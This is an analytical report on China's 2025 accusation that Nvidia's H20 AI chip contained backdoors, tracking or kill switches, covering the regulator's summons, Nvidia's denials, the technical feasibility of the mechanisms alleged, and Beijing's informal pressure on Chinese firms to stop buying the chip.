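
Intel's experience was much milder. In 2024 the officially backed Cyber Security Association of China called for a comprehensive review of Intel's products, citing what it called recurring vulnerabilities and high failure rates. Intel replied that it had always put product safety and quality first and promised to address the concerns, according to ABS News Service's *China Warns of Security Risks from Bad Actor ‘Back Doors’* (2025). By the time of Nvidia's summons, the government had taken no substantial action against Intel.

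Nvidia was in a worse position than Intel because the CAC itself had taken public action, but no official had mentioned a cybersecurity review. Geopolitechs wrote that Nvidia had a decent chance of satisfying the regulator, since relations between China and the United States had recently improved, but that a review remained likely if Nvidia failed and Washington kept pressing for location checks. Nvidia also faced a separate antitrust investigation, which China's market regulator had opened in December 2024.

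### The two weeks before the summons

In mid-July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced in Beijing that the US would allow H20 sales again. According to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, the Chinese government gave a low-key response, repeating its usual objections to using trade and technology as political weapons. American officials then said publicly that the H20 was far from America's best chip, which made Chinese commentators more sceptical of it. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that the US had lifted the ban at China's request.

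Huang gave a different account in August, saying that the Chinese side had "requested and urged us to secure licenses for the H20s" for some time (Kurtenbach, 2025, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*). Both accounts could be true if Chinese officials had pressed Nvidia privately without raising the chip in the trade talks.

On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, published a warning on the social network WeChat titled "Beware of Invisible Espionage Channels Around You". Chinascope's *China's Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech 'Backdoors'* summarises the warning, which said that some foreign chips, smart devices and software might contain backdoors planted during design or manufacture. The ministry said a manufacturer could then send a signal to turn on a camera or microphone, or to make a device collect data. It added that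 attackers could also get in through software updates and remote maintenance. It urged organisations that handle secrets to use Chinese chips and operating systems, and advised users to check their device logs and watch for unusual network traffic.

Neither Chinascope nor ABS News Service reports that the ministry mentioned Nvidia or the H20. Its main examples were about spying through consumer devices, and a data-centre chip has no camera or microphone. But the ministry warned about backdoors in foreign chips two days before the White House published its AI Action Plan, so the concern cannot have originated with the plan, though the plan gave the CAC a new reason to act.

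American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July for their third round of high-level trade talks, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The talks ended without a final announcement on tariffs. News of Nvidia's extra H20 order came out on the second day. So much happened in those two weeks that the timing alone cannot show which event prompted the summons, though analysts have drawn various conclusions from it about Beijing's motives.

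### Nvidia's denial and the *People's Daily*

Nvidia replied the same evening, telling the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* by email that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In the English version, which Tang quotes, the company denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

This answered the claim about remote shutdown directly, since switching off someone else's chip is a form of control. It was less direct on tracking, which Nvidia did not mention. A chip could report its location without letting anyone control it, and whether such a report would count as "access" depends on how the word is defined. Nvidia may have meant to deny tracking as well, but a suspicious regulator would have noticed that it had not said so.

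The next afternoon the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, published a commentary on social media headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" It said Nvidia must provide "convincing security proofs" to regain the market's trust, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence* reports that the commentary compared protecting cybersecurity to defending national territory and said a backdoor could stop electric cars in the middle of a motorway or make equipment fail during remote surgery.

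These examples exaggerate what disabling an H20 could do. The chip is in a data centre, so switching it off would stop a car or an operation only if the equipment relied on that data centre in real time and had no backup. A more realistic danger was that a Chinese company could lose the computers it used to train and run its AI models. The *People's Daily* also did not explain what proof would satisfy it.

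Other commentators in the state press were more careful. In the *China Daily* article *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, Ma (2025) wrote that the risks would damage Nvidia's business worldwide "if validated". Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, told Ma that real backdoors would be Nvidia's "self-dug grave", because customers everywhere might abandon its chips. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, said that adding tracking to a chip was technically possible but did not claim that Nvidia had done it. Pan's point also gives some reason to doubt the accusation, since Nvidia would have risked its worldwide sales by hiding a backdoor in a chip for one market.

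### No published outcome

There is no public sign that the CAC published a finding about the H20, opened a cybersecurity review of it or formally closed the matter. The Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Commerce referred early questions to other departments, according to TMTPost.

MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025) describes a technical analysis by Chinese cybersecurity experts that appeared in an outlet tied to the CAC about a week after the summons. The experts warned that the H20 might expose its users to surveillance and data theft or allow someone to interfere with AI development. They also called for stronger reviews to detect backdoors and firmware flaws in imported chips. The analysis was the nearest thing to a finding, but it described potential risks and was not a CAC ruling.

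Nvidia responded to the regulator. On 22 August, Huang said that the accusation had surprised the company and that it was discussing the matter with Beijing. He told reporters that Nvidia had "made very clear and put to rest" that the H20 had no backdoors. He then added that he hoped Nvidia's response would be sufficient, so the CAC had evidently not told him that it was.

It is not publicly known what documents Nvidia handed over, whether the CAC or anyone working for it tested an H20, or who the American experts were. The CAC announced both the start and the result of its review of Micron, so the lack of such an announcement about Nvidia is fairly good evidence that there was no formal review. It is much weaker evidence of what officials concluded, because a summons can end without a public decision. The CAC could have accepted Nvidia's answer, rejected it or left the question open.

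## Could an H20 be tracked or shut down?

Nvidia could have designed an H20 that outsiders could track or switch off, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The two sides made their fullest public arguments in August 2025. Nvidia posted a long denial on 5 August, and on 10 August a social media account with ties to Chinese state television explained how such a chip might work. Nvidia mostly argued that kill switches are dangerous, while the account mostly argued that they are possible. Both arguments could be right, and neither depends on what is inside an H20.

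### Nvidia's post of 5 August

Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* attributes the statement to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber did not mention China, the CAC or the H20. He was arguing against "pundits and policymakers" who wanted chips that someone else could disable, so he was responding to US policymakers as much as to the Chinese government.

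Nvidia's 31 July denial had covered only remote access and control. Reber went further by saying that the chips also contained no spyware. Most people would consider secret location reporting a form of spyware, so this came closer to denying tracking, but he did not say outright that the chips could not report their location.

His main technical argument was about single points of failure, meaning parts whose loss or capture brings down a whole system. Security engineers try to avoid them by adding layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another. A kill switch would create a single point of failure by putting control of every chip in one place. Nvidia's chips are also in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so an attacker who took over the switch could do harm far beyond AI companies.

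How much this matters depends on the design. Under an operating licence, which lets a chip run only until someone renews its permission, an attacker could stop the chips without stealing the secret key, by blocking renewals for long enough. Splitting the key among several governments would make it harder to steal, but more parties would then have to respond before a chip could keep running. A location check based on timed replies carries much less of this danger because it gives nobody control of the chip. Reber's argument is therefore strong against kill switches but weak against the location checks that the Chip Security Act would have required.

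Supporters of built-in controls had pointed out that owners can find or wipe a lost phone remotely. Reber replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He wrote that Nvidia supplied software for diagnosing faults, monitoring performance and installing fixes, always with the customer's knowledge and consent. A kill switch wired into the chip, he argued, would be a flaw that the customer could not remove. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Some American car lenders do something similar.

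Reber's distinction leaves out firmware and drivers. Most of the Chinese claims concern these rather than fixed circuits. The chip needs Nvidia's firmware to run, and customers cannot read the source code or replace the firmware with their own, so it is neither optional nor under the user's control. The drivers, the programs through which a server's main processor operates the chip, raise a similar problem.

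### What each side made of the Clipper chip

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip. In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T launched a device that encrypted business calls. The US government wanted to be able to listen in, so in 1993 it introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with an algorithm from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The government kept a way to recover the key and decrypt each call, an arrangement called "key escrow". Security researchers found serious flaws in the system, and the government gave up the project within about three years.

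Reber's lesson was that a backdoor built for one government creates a weakness that others can exploit, and that people stop trusting a system once they know it has one. Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) told the same story but concluded that American officials had learned to install their backdoors quietly, though it gave no later example. Ma and Wu's *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are many ways to put backdoors in chips," 2025), published in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Nvidia's own criticism of the Clipper chip as evidence against American intelligence agencies.

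The Clipper chip is only loosely comparable to the H20. It let officials read messages, whereas a kill switch would let them stop a machine and a location check would do neither. The government had also announced the Clipper chip, so people could object to it before buying it, while the CAC suspected the H20 of having a function its buyers didn't know about. The commercial lesson is more relevant, since customers may avoid a chip they believe a government controls, whether or not it does.

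### The Yuyuan Tantian article

Yuyuan Tantian is a WeChat account connected to the state broadcaster, China Central Television. According to Tom's Hardware's *China state media says Nvidia H20 GPUs are unsafe and outdated*, Beijing often uses accounts like this to signal a change of position without committing itself. Yuyuan Tantian's article is therefore useful evidence of what officials wanted Chinese companies to think, but it was not a finding by the CAC.

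The account described three ways to build a backdoor into an H20 and argued that Nvidia's chips already had most of what American researchers wanted for controlling them. It cited unnamed professionals and an expert at Qianxin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, who said remote shutdown and tracking were technically feasible. It did not report that anyone had opened, tested or monitored an H20.

| Claimed mechanism | What it would need | Would it work without an internet connection? | How an inspector might find it |
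|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown circuit in the power module | Extra circuitry, added during design or manufacture | Yes with a timer, no with a remote command | Images of the hardware compared with the design; long test runs |
| Start-up firmware that checks conditions | Firmware signed by Nvidia, and a source for the facts it checks | Yes for an expiry date, no for a measured location | Review of the source code; starting the chip under varied conditions |
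| Instructions in a CUDA or driver update | A customer who installs the update | Yes for a shutdown, no for sending data out | Comparison of software versions; monitoring of network traffic |
| Governance functions already on the chip | New firmware, and usually outside servers | Partly, depending on the function | Nvidia's technical documents; firmware review |

### A shutdown circuit in the power module

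In Yuyuan Tantian's first scenario, Nvidia adds a circuit to the H20's power management module. Once the chip has run for a set time, or its temperature or voltage reaches a set value, the circuit cuts the power or changes the voltage enough to make the chip malfunction. The account gave the example of a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use.

A timer like this would work offline, but it would not be a remote shutdown. Whoever built it would have to choose the moment in advance and could not bring it forward in a crisis or spare a particular customer. Chinese companies had also been running H20s for about a year, so chips with the 500-hour timer in the example would already have stopped, since 500 hours is less than 21 days. This does not rule out a much longer timer, or a circuit that waits for an unusual combination of voltage and temperature.

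Qianxin's researchers described another version to Ma and Wu, in which the same circuit responds to a remote command. That would be a real kill switch, but the command would have to get through the customer's firewall and the server's main processor. Someone might disguise it as ordinary data, but the software on its route would still have to deliver it. A customer could block it by keeping the server off the internet.

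The Qianxin expert told Yuyuan Tantian that a circuit of this kind was fairly easy to add during production but expensive. Space on the chip would not be a problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed off-switch made of many small blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block would use less than one two-millionth of them.

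Yuyuan Tantian also argued that a backdoor in the H20 would cause no collateral damage, because Nvidia sold almost all H20s to China. But the H20 uses the same die as the H100, so a backdoor circuit in the silicon would also be in chips that American companies had bought, unless Nvidia made a different version of the die for the H20. Nvidia could also put the circuit in both chips and activate it only in H20s. If Nvidia instead added a part beside the die, it could do so only on H20 boards, but an inspector would be much more likely to find it there.

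### Start-up firmware that checks conditions

In the second scenario, the firmware that starts the chip would check some condition, such as the chip's location or whether it had valid authorisation. If the check failed, the chip would not start, or it would lose some features or run more slowly.

This is the most plausible of the scenarios because part of the mechanism it needs already exists. Ansari, drawing on work by RAND, writes that Nvidia fixes secret keys in each H100 during manufacture and that the chip checks its firmware's signature when it starts. The H20 probably does the same, since it has the same die, but Nvidia has published little about it. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, user 12150073 asked for an official data sheet and was only told to contact the sales team.

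Checking a licence or a location requires more than checking a signature. To check a licence, the firmware would need a clock that the owner could not change and a way to receive renewals. To check a location, it would need location data. Nothing published about the H20 suggests that it has a satellite-positioning receiver. The chip could exchange timed messages with a trusted server to estimate its location, but only if it had a network connection.

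A reader's comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) raises the question of what a chip on an isolated network would do when it could not complete the check. If it starts anyway, the customer can defeat the control by disconnecting it. If it does not start, the customer discovers the control the first time the network is down. A designer could delay discovery by allowing months between checks, and an inspector would then need to isolate the chip for months to notice the control.

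In April 2026, Ansari rated off-switches built into hardware as still needing research and development, the grade for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Eight months earlier, the CAC had cited experts as saying that Nvidia's remote shutdown was mature. The rating is good evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence against a crude backdoor. American researchers wanted a switch that would still work when the owner knew about it and attacked it in a laboratory. A secret switch would only have to go unnoticed, which is easier to engineer.

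### Instructions in CUDA and driver updates

Yuyuan Tantian considered software, alone or combined with hardware, the most flexible route and named CUDA as one important tool. Customers who want CUDA's newest features must install updated software, and an update could include instructions to activate a backdoor. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told Ma and Wu that drivers for AI chips were complex enough to hide such code and that nobody could fully check every update. He said a driver could determine a machine's location from nearby Wi-Fi signals. Few data-centre servers have Wi-Fi, but a driver could get similar information from the addresses on the local network.

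A driver update is a realistic way to attack a server. Drivers have extensive access to the machine they run on, so a malicious one might copy files or stop the chip. This would not require a special circuit in the H20, so the same risk comes with any company's closed drivers. Some of the account's other examples, such as recording keystrokes and capturing screens, suit an office computer better than a rack of AI chips.

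The customer also has to install the update. A careful data-centre operator can test it on a few machines first, keep the old version and block unexpected outgoing traffic. Testing would catch an update that disabled the machines immediately, but could miss one with a delayed trigger. Refusing all updates would avoid that risk, but the operator would miss fixes for security flaws, and newer models might not run well on the old software.

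Some IT specialists cited by Asia Times thought that Nvidia could locate its chips with two existing management programs, the Nvidia Management Library and Data Center GPU Manager, because every chip has a unique serial number. Data-centre operators use these programs to monitor their own chips, so the programs would help Nvidia find an H20 only if the information left the customer's network. Huang had said in May 2025 that finding the chips after sale was impossible, and Nvidia offered customers optional location software only later.

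Neither Chinese article identified an update that contained tracking or shutdown code. This claim would have been the easiest to document, because an investigator who found such an update could publish its version number for others to check.

### Governance functions already on the chip

The account's final technical argument relied on the 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that, according to the report, Nvidia's AI chips already had most of the functions needed for "on-chip governance", although some were not yet active. The account listed four functions: locking a chip that has no valid licence, tracking its location, recording how people use it, and restricting what it can do.

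Aarne and colleagues described existing components, such as secure start-up and protected keys, that chipmakers still had to build into a secure system. Yuyuan Tantian did not distinguish these components from the proposed functions.

Of the proposed controls, recording use is the closest to reality, because the H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and power consumption. According to Ansari, Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and they would be poorly protected against an owner who wanted to falsify them. Location tracking is next, since it mainly lacked the firmware and servers. For licences, RAND proposed that a chip drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired, but Nvidia would still have had to build this. Restricting the size of a cluster would require limits on communication between chips that, according to Ansari, do not yet exist.

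This was Yuyuan Tantian's most substantial evidence because it referred to real components in Nvidia's products. But the report was about AI chips in general, and a key that can prove a chip's identity does not switch the chip off.

### Ordinary control over firmware

Nvidia does have power over an H20 after selling it. If the H20 works like the H100, it accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia decides which firmware the chip can run. This protects customers, because an attacker cannot easily replace the firmware with a malicious version. But Nvidia could also one day sign firmware that contains a licence check, and the chip would accept it.

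That power is not in itself a backdoor. Nvidia openly signs its firmware, and signing does not connect it to a chip in someone else's building. The customer would still have to install the new version. A backdoor would be a hidden function that let Nvidia or the US government bypass the customer's choice. A Chinese buyer might reasonably worry about both, but an inspector can look for a backdoor, while the dependence on Nvidia's signature will last as long as the customer uses the chip.

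Other companies openly exercise similar control. Intel On Demand, which RAND compared to its own licensing proposal, lets customers pay to unlock features already built into a processor. This is evidence that a manufacturer can use licences to control parts of a chip after sale, but it is not evidence either way about whether Nvidia secretly did so in the H20.

Qianxin offered Ma and Wu a more suspicious example, Intel's Management Engine, a small separate controller that has accompanied almost all Intel processors since 2008. In 2017, researchers at a Russian security company found an undocumented setting in its firmware that turned the controller off. Qianxin called the setting a possible "backdoor switch" and said the NSA might have asked for it. The setting is an odd example of a backdoor because it disabled the component that worried people. It does show that a large American chipmaker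 had shipped a function its customers did not know about, and that outsiders could find one.

Zhou also raised the possibility that an intelligence agency had planted a backdoor without the manufacturer's knowledge. He said that an American agency had once broken into a US disk-drive company and put malicious code in the firmware of new drives. In that case, Nvidia's denial could be sincere but wrong. To do the same through the H20's firmware, though, an agency would need Nvidia's signing key, help from inside the company, or a flaw in the way the chip checks signatures.

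### Trackers hidden in shipments

Three days after Yuyuan Tantian's article, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced AI chips. The story, which Maritime Professional ran as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), cited two people with direct knowledge of the practice. They said the authorities used the trackers only in selected shipments that were under investigation and that the authorities considered at high risk of illegal diversion to China.

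Five other people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from the American manufacturers Dell and Super Micro. The trackers were usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging and others inside the servers. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone.

BIS typically took part, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI sometimes did. American investigators have put trackers in shipments for decades. In 1985, customs officers intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Companies may agree to the tracking, but agents can also do it without telling them. In *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, Nusca (2025) thought the server makers were about as likely to have known as not. Dell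 said it was unaware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia declined to comment.

A tracker of this kind is a device, separate from the chip, that reveals where a box or a server has gone. It cannot switch the chip off or show what the chip is computing, and it stops being useful when someone removes it. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched smuggled servers for trackers. A US court filing from that August quotes a message telling a suspected smuggler to "look for it carefully".

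The story makes one part of the Chinese suspicion more believable, because American agents had hidden devices in hardware they thought was going to China, perhaps without the manufacturers' knowledge. But it is also weak evidence against the idea that Nvidia's chips were already transmitting their location. Investigators who could locate a chip remotely would have had less reason to hide a phone-sized device in its box, though an intelligence agency with a secret method might not share it with customs officers.

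### The energy-efficiency figure

Yuyuan Tantian also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, though neither point concerns security. It wrote that the chip had about 20% of the H100's computing power and also that its performance was 28% lower, but these figures cannot both describe the same thing. According to the specifications, the H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power. It also has more memory bandwidth, which Yuyuan Tantian did not mention and which makes it faster than the H100 at some inference work.

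The environmental complaint was more precise. Yuyuan Tantian put the H20's efficiency at about 0.37 TFLOPS per watt. It said that server chips of this type needed 0.5 to reach the "energy-saving" level and 1.0 to reach the "advanced" level. The first number matches the specifications for 16-bit arithmetic:

148 TFLOPS ÷ 400 W = 0.37 TFLOPS per watt

With 8-bit numbers, the H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second, and the result doubles to 0.74, above the threshold. The account did not specify which arithmetic the threshold assumed. The H100 reaches about 1.4 with 16-bit numbers at its full 700 watts and would pass both levels. The H20 scores badly because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed by 85% to comply with US rules, while its power draw fell by only 43%.

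The source of the threshold is less clear. Yuyuan Tantian cited the Chinese government's action plan for data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, which contains no figure in TFLOPS per watt. The plan directs new data centres to buy servers that reach the energy-saving level in two separate standards. *关于发布《重点用能产品设备能效先进水平、节能水平和准入水平（2024年版）》的通知* (2024), an earlier notice from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, sorts servers and other equipment into "advanced", "energy-saving" and minimum levels. Two of these names match those Yuyuan Tantian used, so the numbers probably come from detailed standards of this kind.

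The problem had been reported before the account's August article. In March 2025 Quartz, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the H20 did not meet the commission's efficiency requirements and that Nvidia executives were seeking a meeting with the commission's chairman. But arithmetic performance per watt is a poor measure for inference that depends on memory bandwidth, where the H20 provides 10 gigabytes per second per watt, compared with the H100's 4.8. Switching to Chinese chips would not have saved power either. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) described the Nvidia chips that Beijing had restricted by then as more energy-efficient than their Chinese counterparts.

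### What could prove a chip clean

The *People's Daily* had demanded security proofs from Nvidia, Reuters reported in *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, published by The Standard. No company can completely prove that a chip has no hidden function, because a backdoor could activate only under conditions that nobody tested.

Suppose a hidden circuit responds only to one secret 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion possibilities, so a tester trying a billion every second would need almost 300 years on average to find it. Meanwhile, the chip would pass every ordinary test. Ma and Wu quoted a more practical reason for doubt from Liu Xinran, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Liu said outsiders could not verify the chip quickly because Nvidia keeps most of the H20's design secret and does not publish the code of its key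 drivers and firmware.

Nvidia could have reduced the doubt by letting independent specialists read the firmware's source code. They might have found code that reported a chip's location or checked an expiry date, if there was any. They would also have needed to confirm that the code they read was the code on the chips, for example by building the firmware themselves and comparing the result with Nvidia's signed version. Attestation can report which firmware a chip is running, but it depends on Nvidia's own keys and circuits, so a regulator that suspects Nvidia cannot rely on it alone. Each new firmware version would need another review.

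Checking the silicon is slower. A laboratory can take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design, but this destroys the chip and requires a design the inspectors trust. Comparing an H20 with an H100 could reveal circuits added only for China, but not any that Nvidia had put in both. A few thousand suspicious transistors among 80 billion are also easy to overlook.

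Sampling helps if someone has altered only some of the chips. If one in a hundred H20s had an extra circuit, and inspectors could always recognise it, examining 300 random chips would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. If Nvidia had put the circuit in every H20, one chip would be enough. Recognising the circuit is the hard part, and examining more chips does not make that easier.

A cheaper option is to monitor everything a server sends for several months and look for messages that engineers cannot explain, much as the Ministry of State Security recommended in July. This could uncover a chip that regularly reported its location, but not a function that was still dormant. Ansari describes an auditing framework whose strictest level combines surprise inspections, attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring. The researchers who proposed it did not consider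 that level feasible yet.

A buyer can also limit the risk without knowing whether the H20 can be tracked or shut down remotely. An H20 on an isolated network cannot report its location to anyone outside or receive an outside command to stop. The main remaining dangers are a built-in timer and updates that people carry in by hand. Isolation is practical for a research cluster but much less so for a chatbot that serves millions of people over the internet. Even then, the operator can separate the machines that face the public from those with the AI chips.

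The Chinese side needed only one H20 that reported its location or stopped on command to prove its case, while Nvidia could never have shown that every possible trigger was absent. Investigators had plenty of chips to examine, since Chinese companies had bought around a million H20s in 2024 alone. A government might keep a real backdoor secret while it studied it, but the CAC had already made its suspicion public, and a demonstration that other laboratories could repeat would have damaged Nvidia far more than another article about what was technically possible. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was sceptical of the accusation because the CAC had given so little detail, according to a comment under Schneier's post.

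## How Chinese firms were steered away from the H20, August to December 2025

Chinese companies almost stopped buying the H20 in the months after the summons, although Beijing never published a ban. Officials discouraged purchases through meetings, letters and informal instructions, and most of the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources in news reports. Nvidia confirmed in its financial filings that sales collapsed and gave its own explanation.

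### Howard Lutnick's remarks and the first instructions

On 15 July, as Nvidia prepared to resume H20 sales, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended them on CNBC. He said the US was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chip, and ranked the H20 about fourth. The aim, he said, was to sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted by OODA Loop.

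This was a reasonable thing to tell Americans who worried about the sale, since it promised lasting influence over Chinese developers at little risk. In Beijing it sounded like the dependence that the government had spent years trying to escape. The word "addicted" was also a poor choice, because China had fought two wars over the opium trade in the nineteenth century. Some senior Chinese leaders found the remarks "insulting", according to a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources and summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

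The newspaper's sources described a joint effort by three agencies. The CAC, citing security, gave companies including ByteDance and Alibaba "window guidance" to stop ordering H20s. Window guidance is an informal, unpublished instruction that companies tend to follow because they depend on the regulator's goodwill. According to Fudzilla, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology repeated the CAC's warning through more private channels, and the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also urged companies to avoid the chip.

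Lutnick probably sped up this effort rather than starting it. A source close to the regulators said his speech gave them "one more reason to intensify" their push for Chinese chips, which implies they already had others. Chinese companies had also been testing chips from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon more seriously since the American ban in April. The CAC's statement of 31 July did not mention Lutnick.

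Notebookcheck's summary of the same report puts the CAC's guidance within a week of the interview, which would be about nine days before the summons. The technology news site The Information gave a similar account, retold in Hum Urdu's *China urges local firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips over security concerns*. The Information's sources said the CAC called in more than a dozen technology companies shortly after Washington reversed the ban. According to these sources, the regulator told the companies to suspend new purchases until it had finished investigating possible security risks.

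If this is right, the CAC was already holding up orders when it publicly accused Nvidia, and the summons gave companies an official reason for guidance they had heard privately. But the timing is uncertain. Notebookcheck's "within a week" seems to include the summons, which came 16 days after the interview. Reuters' sources were still describing strong Chinese demand on 29 July, so either the guidance had not yet reached every buyer or some buyers hoped it would be temporary.

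The Information's account also helps explain how a temporary pause could last for months. The CAC had tied the pause to the end of an investigation but never announced a result, so companies didn't know when they could safely start buying again. According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, the *Wall Street Journal* likewise reported that Nvidia's chips had to undergo a security review. Neither account establishes that this was a formal cybersecurity review like Micron's.

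### Notices and questions in August

The pressure on buyers became widely known on 12 August. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks discouraging them from using the H20. The notices most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private companies from using it for government or national-security work. The same people said the notices were not an outright ban.

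Nvidia replied that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure", as quoted in Capital Brief's *China tells companies not to use Nvidia H20 chips in fresh guidance*. It added that China had ample supplies of domestic chips. The reply may have been meant to calm officials, but Nvidia's main customers, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, wanted the chips for commercial AI services and still had to guess how far the notices applied to them.

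Reuters's sources gave a somewhat different account. Three people said officials had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to explain their H20 purchases, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*. Two of them said the CAC and other agencies had also met the search company Baidu and some smaller firms. Officials asked the companies why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy from domestic suppliers.

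The officials also raised "information risks", one of which was unrelated to a backdoor. Nvidia required its customers to submit documents for the US government to review, and one source said that officials worried about sensitive information in them, a detail that Harici's *China warns tech giants like Tencent and ByteDance* includes but many accounts omit. A Chinese company applying to buy H20s might have to tell the US government who would use them and for what. Proof that the chips had no backdoor or kill switch would not have removed this concern, which is easier to believe than the kill switch because nobody disputes that US licensing involves paperwork.

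The reports disagree about how firm the guidance was. Bloomberg's sources described discouragement, Reuters' sources described questioning, and sources for The Information and the *Financial Times* described an instruction to stop. Officials may have said different things to different companies, or become stricter over time. Sources may also have interpreted the same words differently, some as advice and others as an order.

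### The 15% deal

While Chinese officials were discouraging purchases, the US government was working out its terms for allowing them. US officials began reviewing licence applications in late July and granted some in August. President Donald Trump then confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*.

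On 27 August Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if the political problems eased. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she said that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the sales, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. A 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

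By November there was still no regulation, but NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* now put the expected charge at "15% or more". The company warned investors that a formal rule could expose it to lawsuits and higher costs, and that it might be unable to pass the charge on to customers. A lawsuit was a real possibility because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The deal gave Chinese critics of the H20 two arguments. The US government had restricted the chip in April on security grounds, then agreed four months later to allow sales in exchange for a share of the proceeds, so critics could reasonably question how serious the security concern had been. The payment also gave Washington a direct financial interest in Chinese purchases of the chip, which made it easier to portray each purchase as a contribution to a rival government's budget.

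Trump also called the H20 "obsolete", presumably to reassure Americans, as Lutnick had tried to do. In doing so, he agreed with Yuyuan Tantian's complaint that the chip was not advanced.

None of this is evidence about what is inside the chip. The CAC had summoned Nvidia before Trump confirmed the 15% deal, so the deal cannot have caused the accusation, although Daily Sabah presents Beijing's security concerns as a response to it.

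### Chips in stock and buyers waiting

In the second half of August, The Information and Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia had asked some suppliers to pause work on the H20. The suppliers included Samsung, which makes memory, and Amkor, which packages chips. Nvidia said only that it constantly managed its supply chain to suit market conditions. Security was at most an indirect reason for the pause. Nvidia already had hundreds of thousands of H20s and few orders it could fill, so making more would have been risky.

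In early September, four people with knowledge of procurement discussions told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, although regulators were strongly discouraging them from buying. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025), the companies wanted reassurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders. Two of the four said the companies were also watching Nvidia's plans for the B30A, a more powerful chip based on its newer Blackwell design.

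The companies had practical reasons for wanting Nvidia's products. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model, R2, on Huawei chips, which delayed the model. A company that agreed to use domestic chips could therefore fall behind its competitors.

Huang said in late August that there was interest in the H20 and that Nvidia had "supply ready to ship". Pressure from Beijing is the most obvious explanation for why so few sales followed, but it may not be the only one. The US had licensed only some customers and had not settled how Nvidia would pay its 15%.

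### The RTX Pro 6000D in September

In September the CAC extended its instructions to another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia designed this workstation chip, which companies can also use for AI, for China to stay outside the US restrictions on advanced AI chips. *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*, a *Financial Times* story by Wu, Leng and Bradshaw (2025), cites three people who said the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba in the week of 15 September to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) confirmed the instruction from its own unnamed sources.

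This was closer to a ban than the August notices had been. Several companies had said they would buy tens of thousands of the chips, and some had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. They then had to tell those suppliers to stop.

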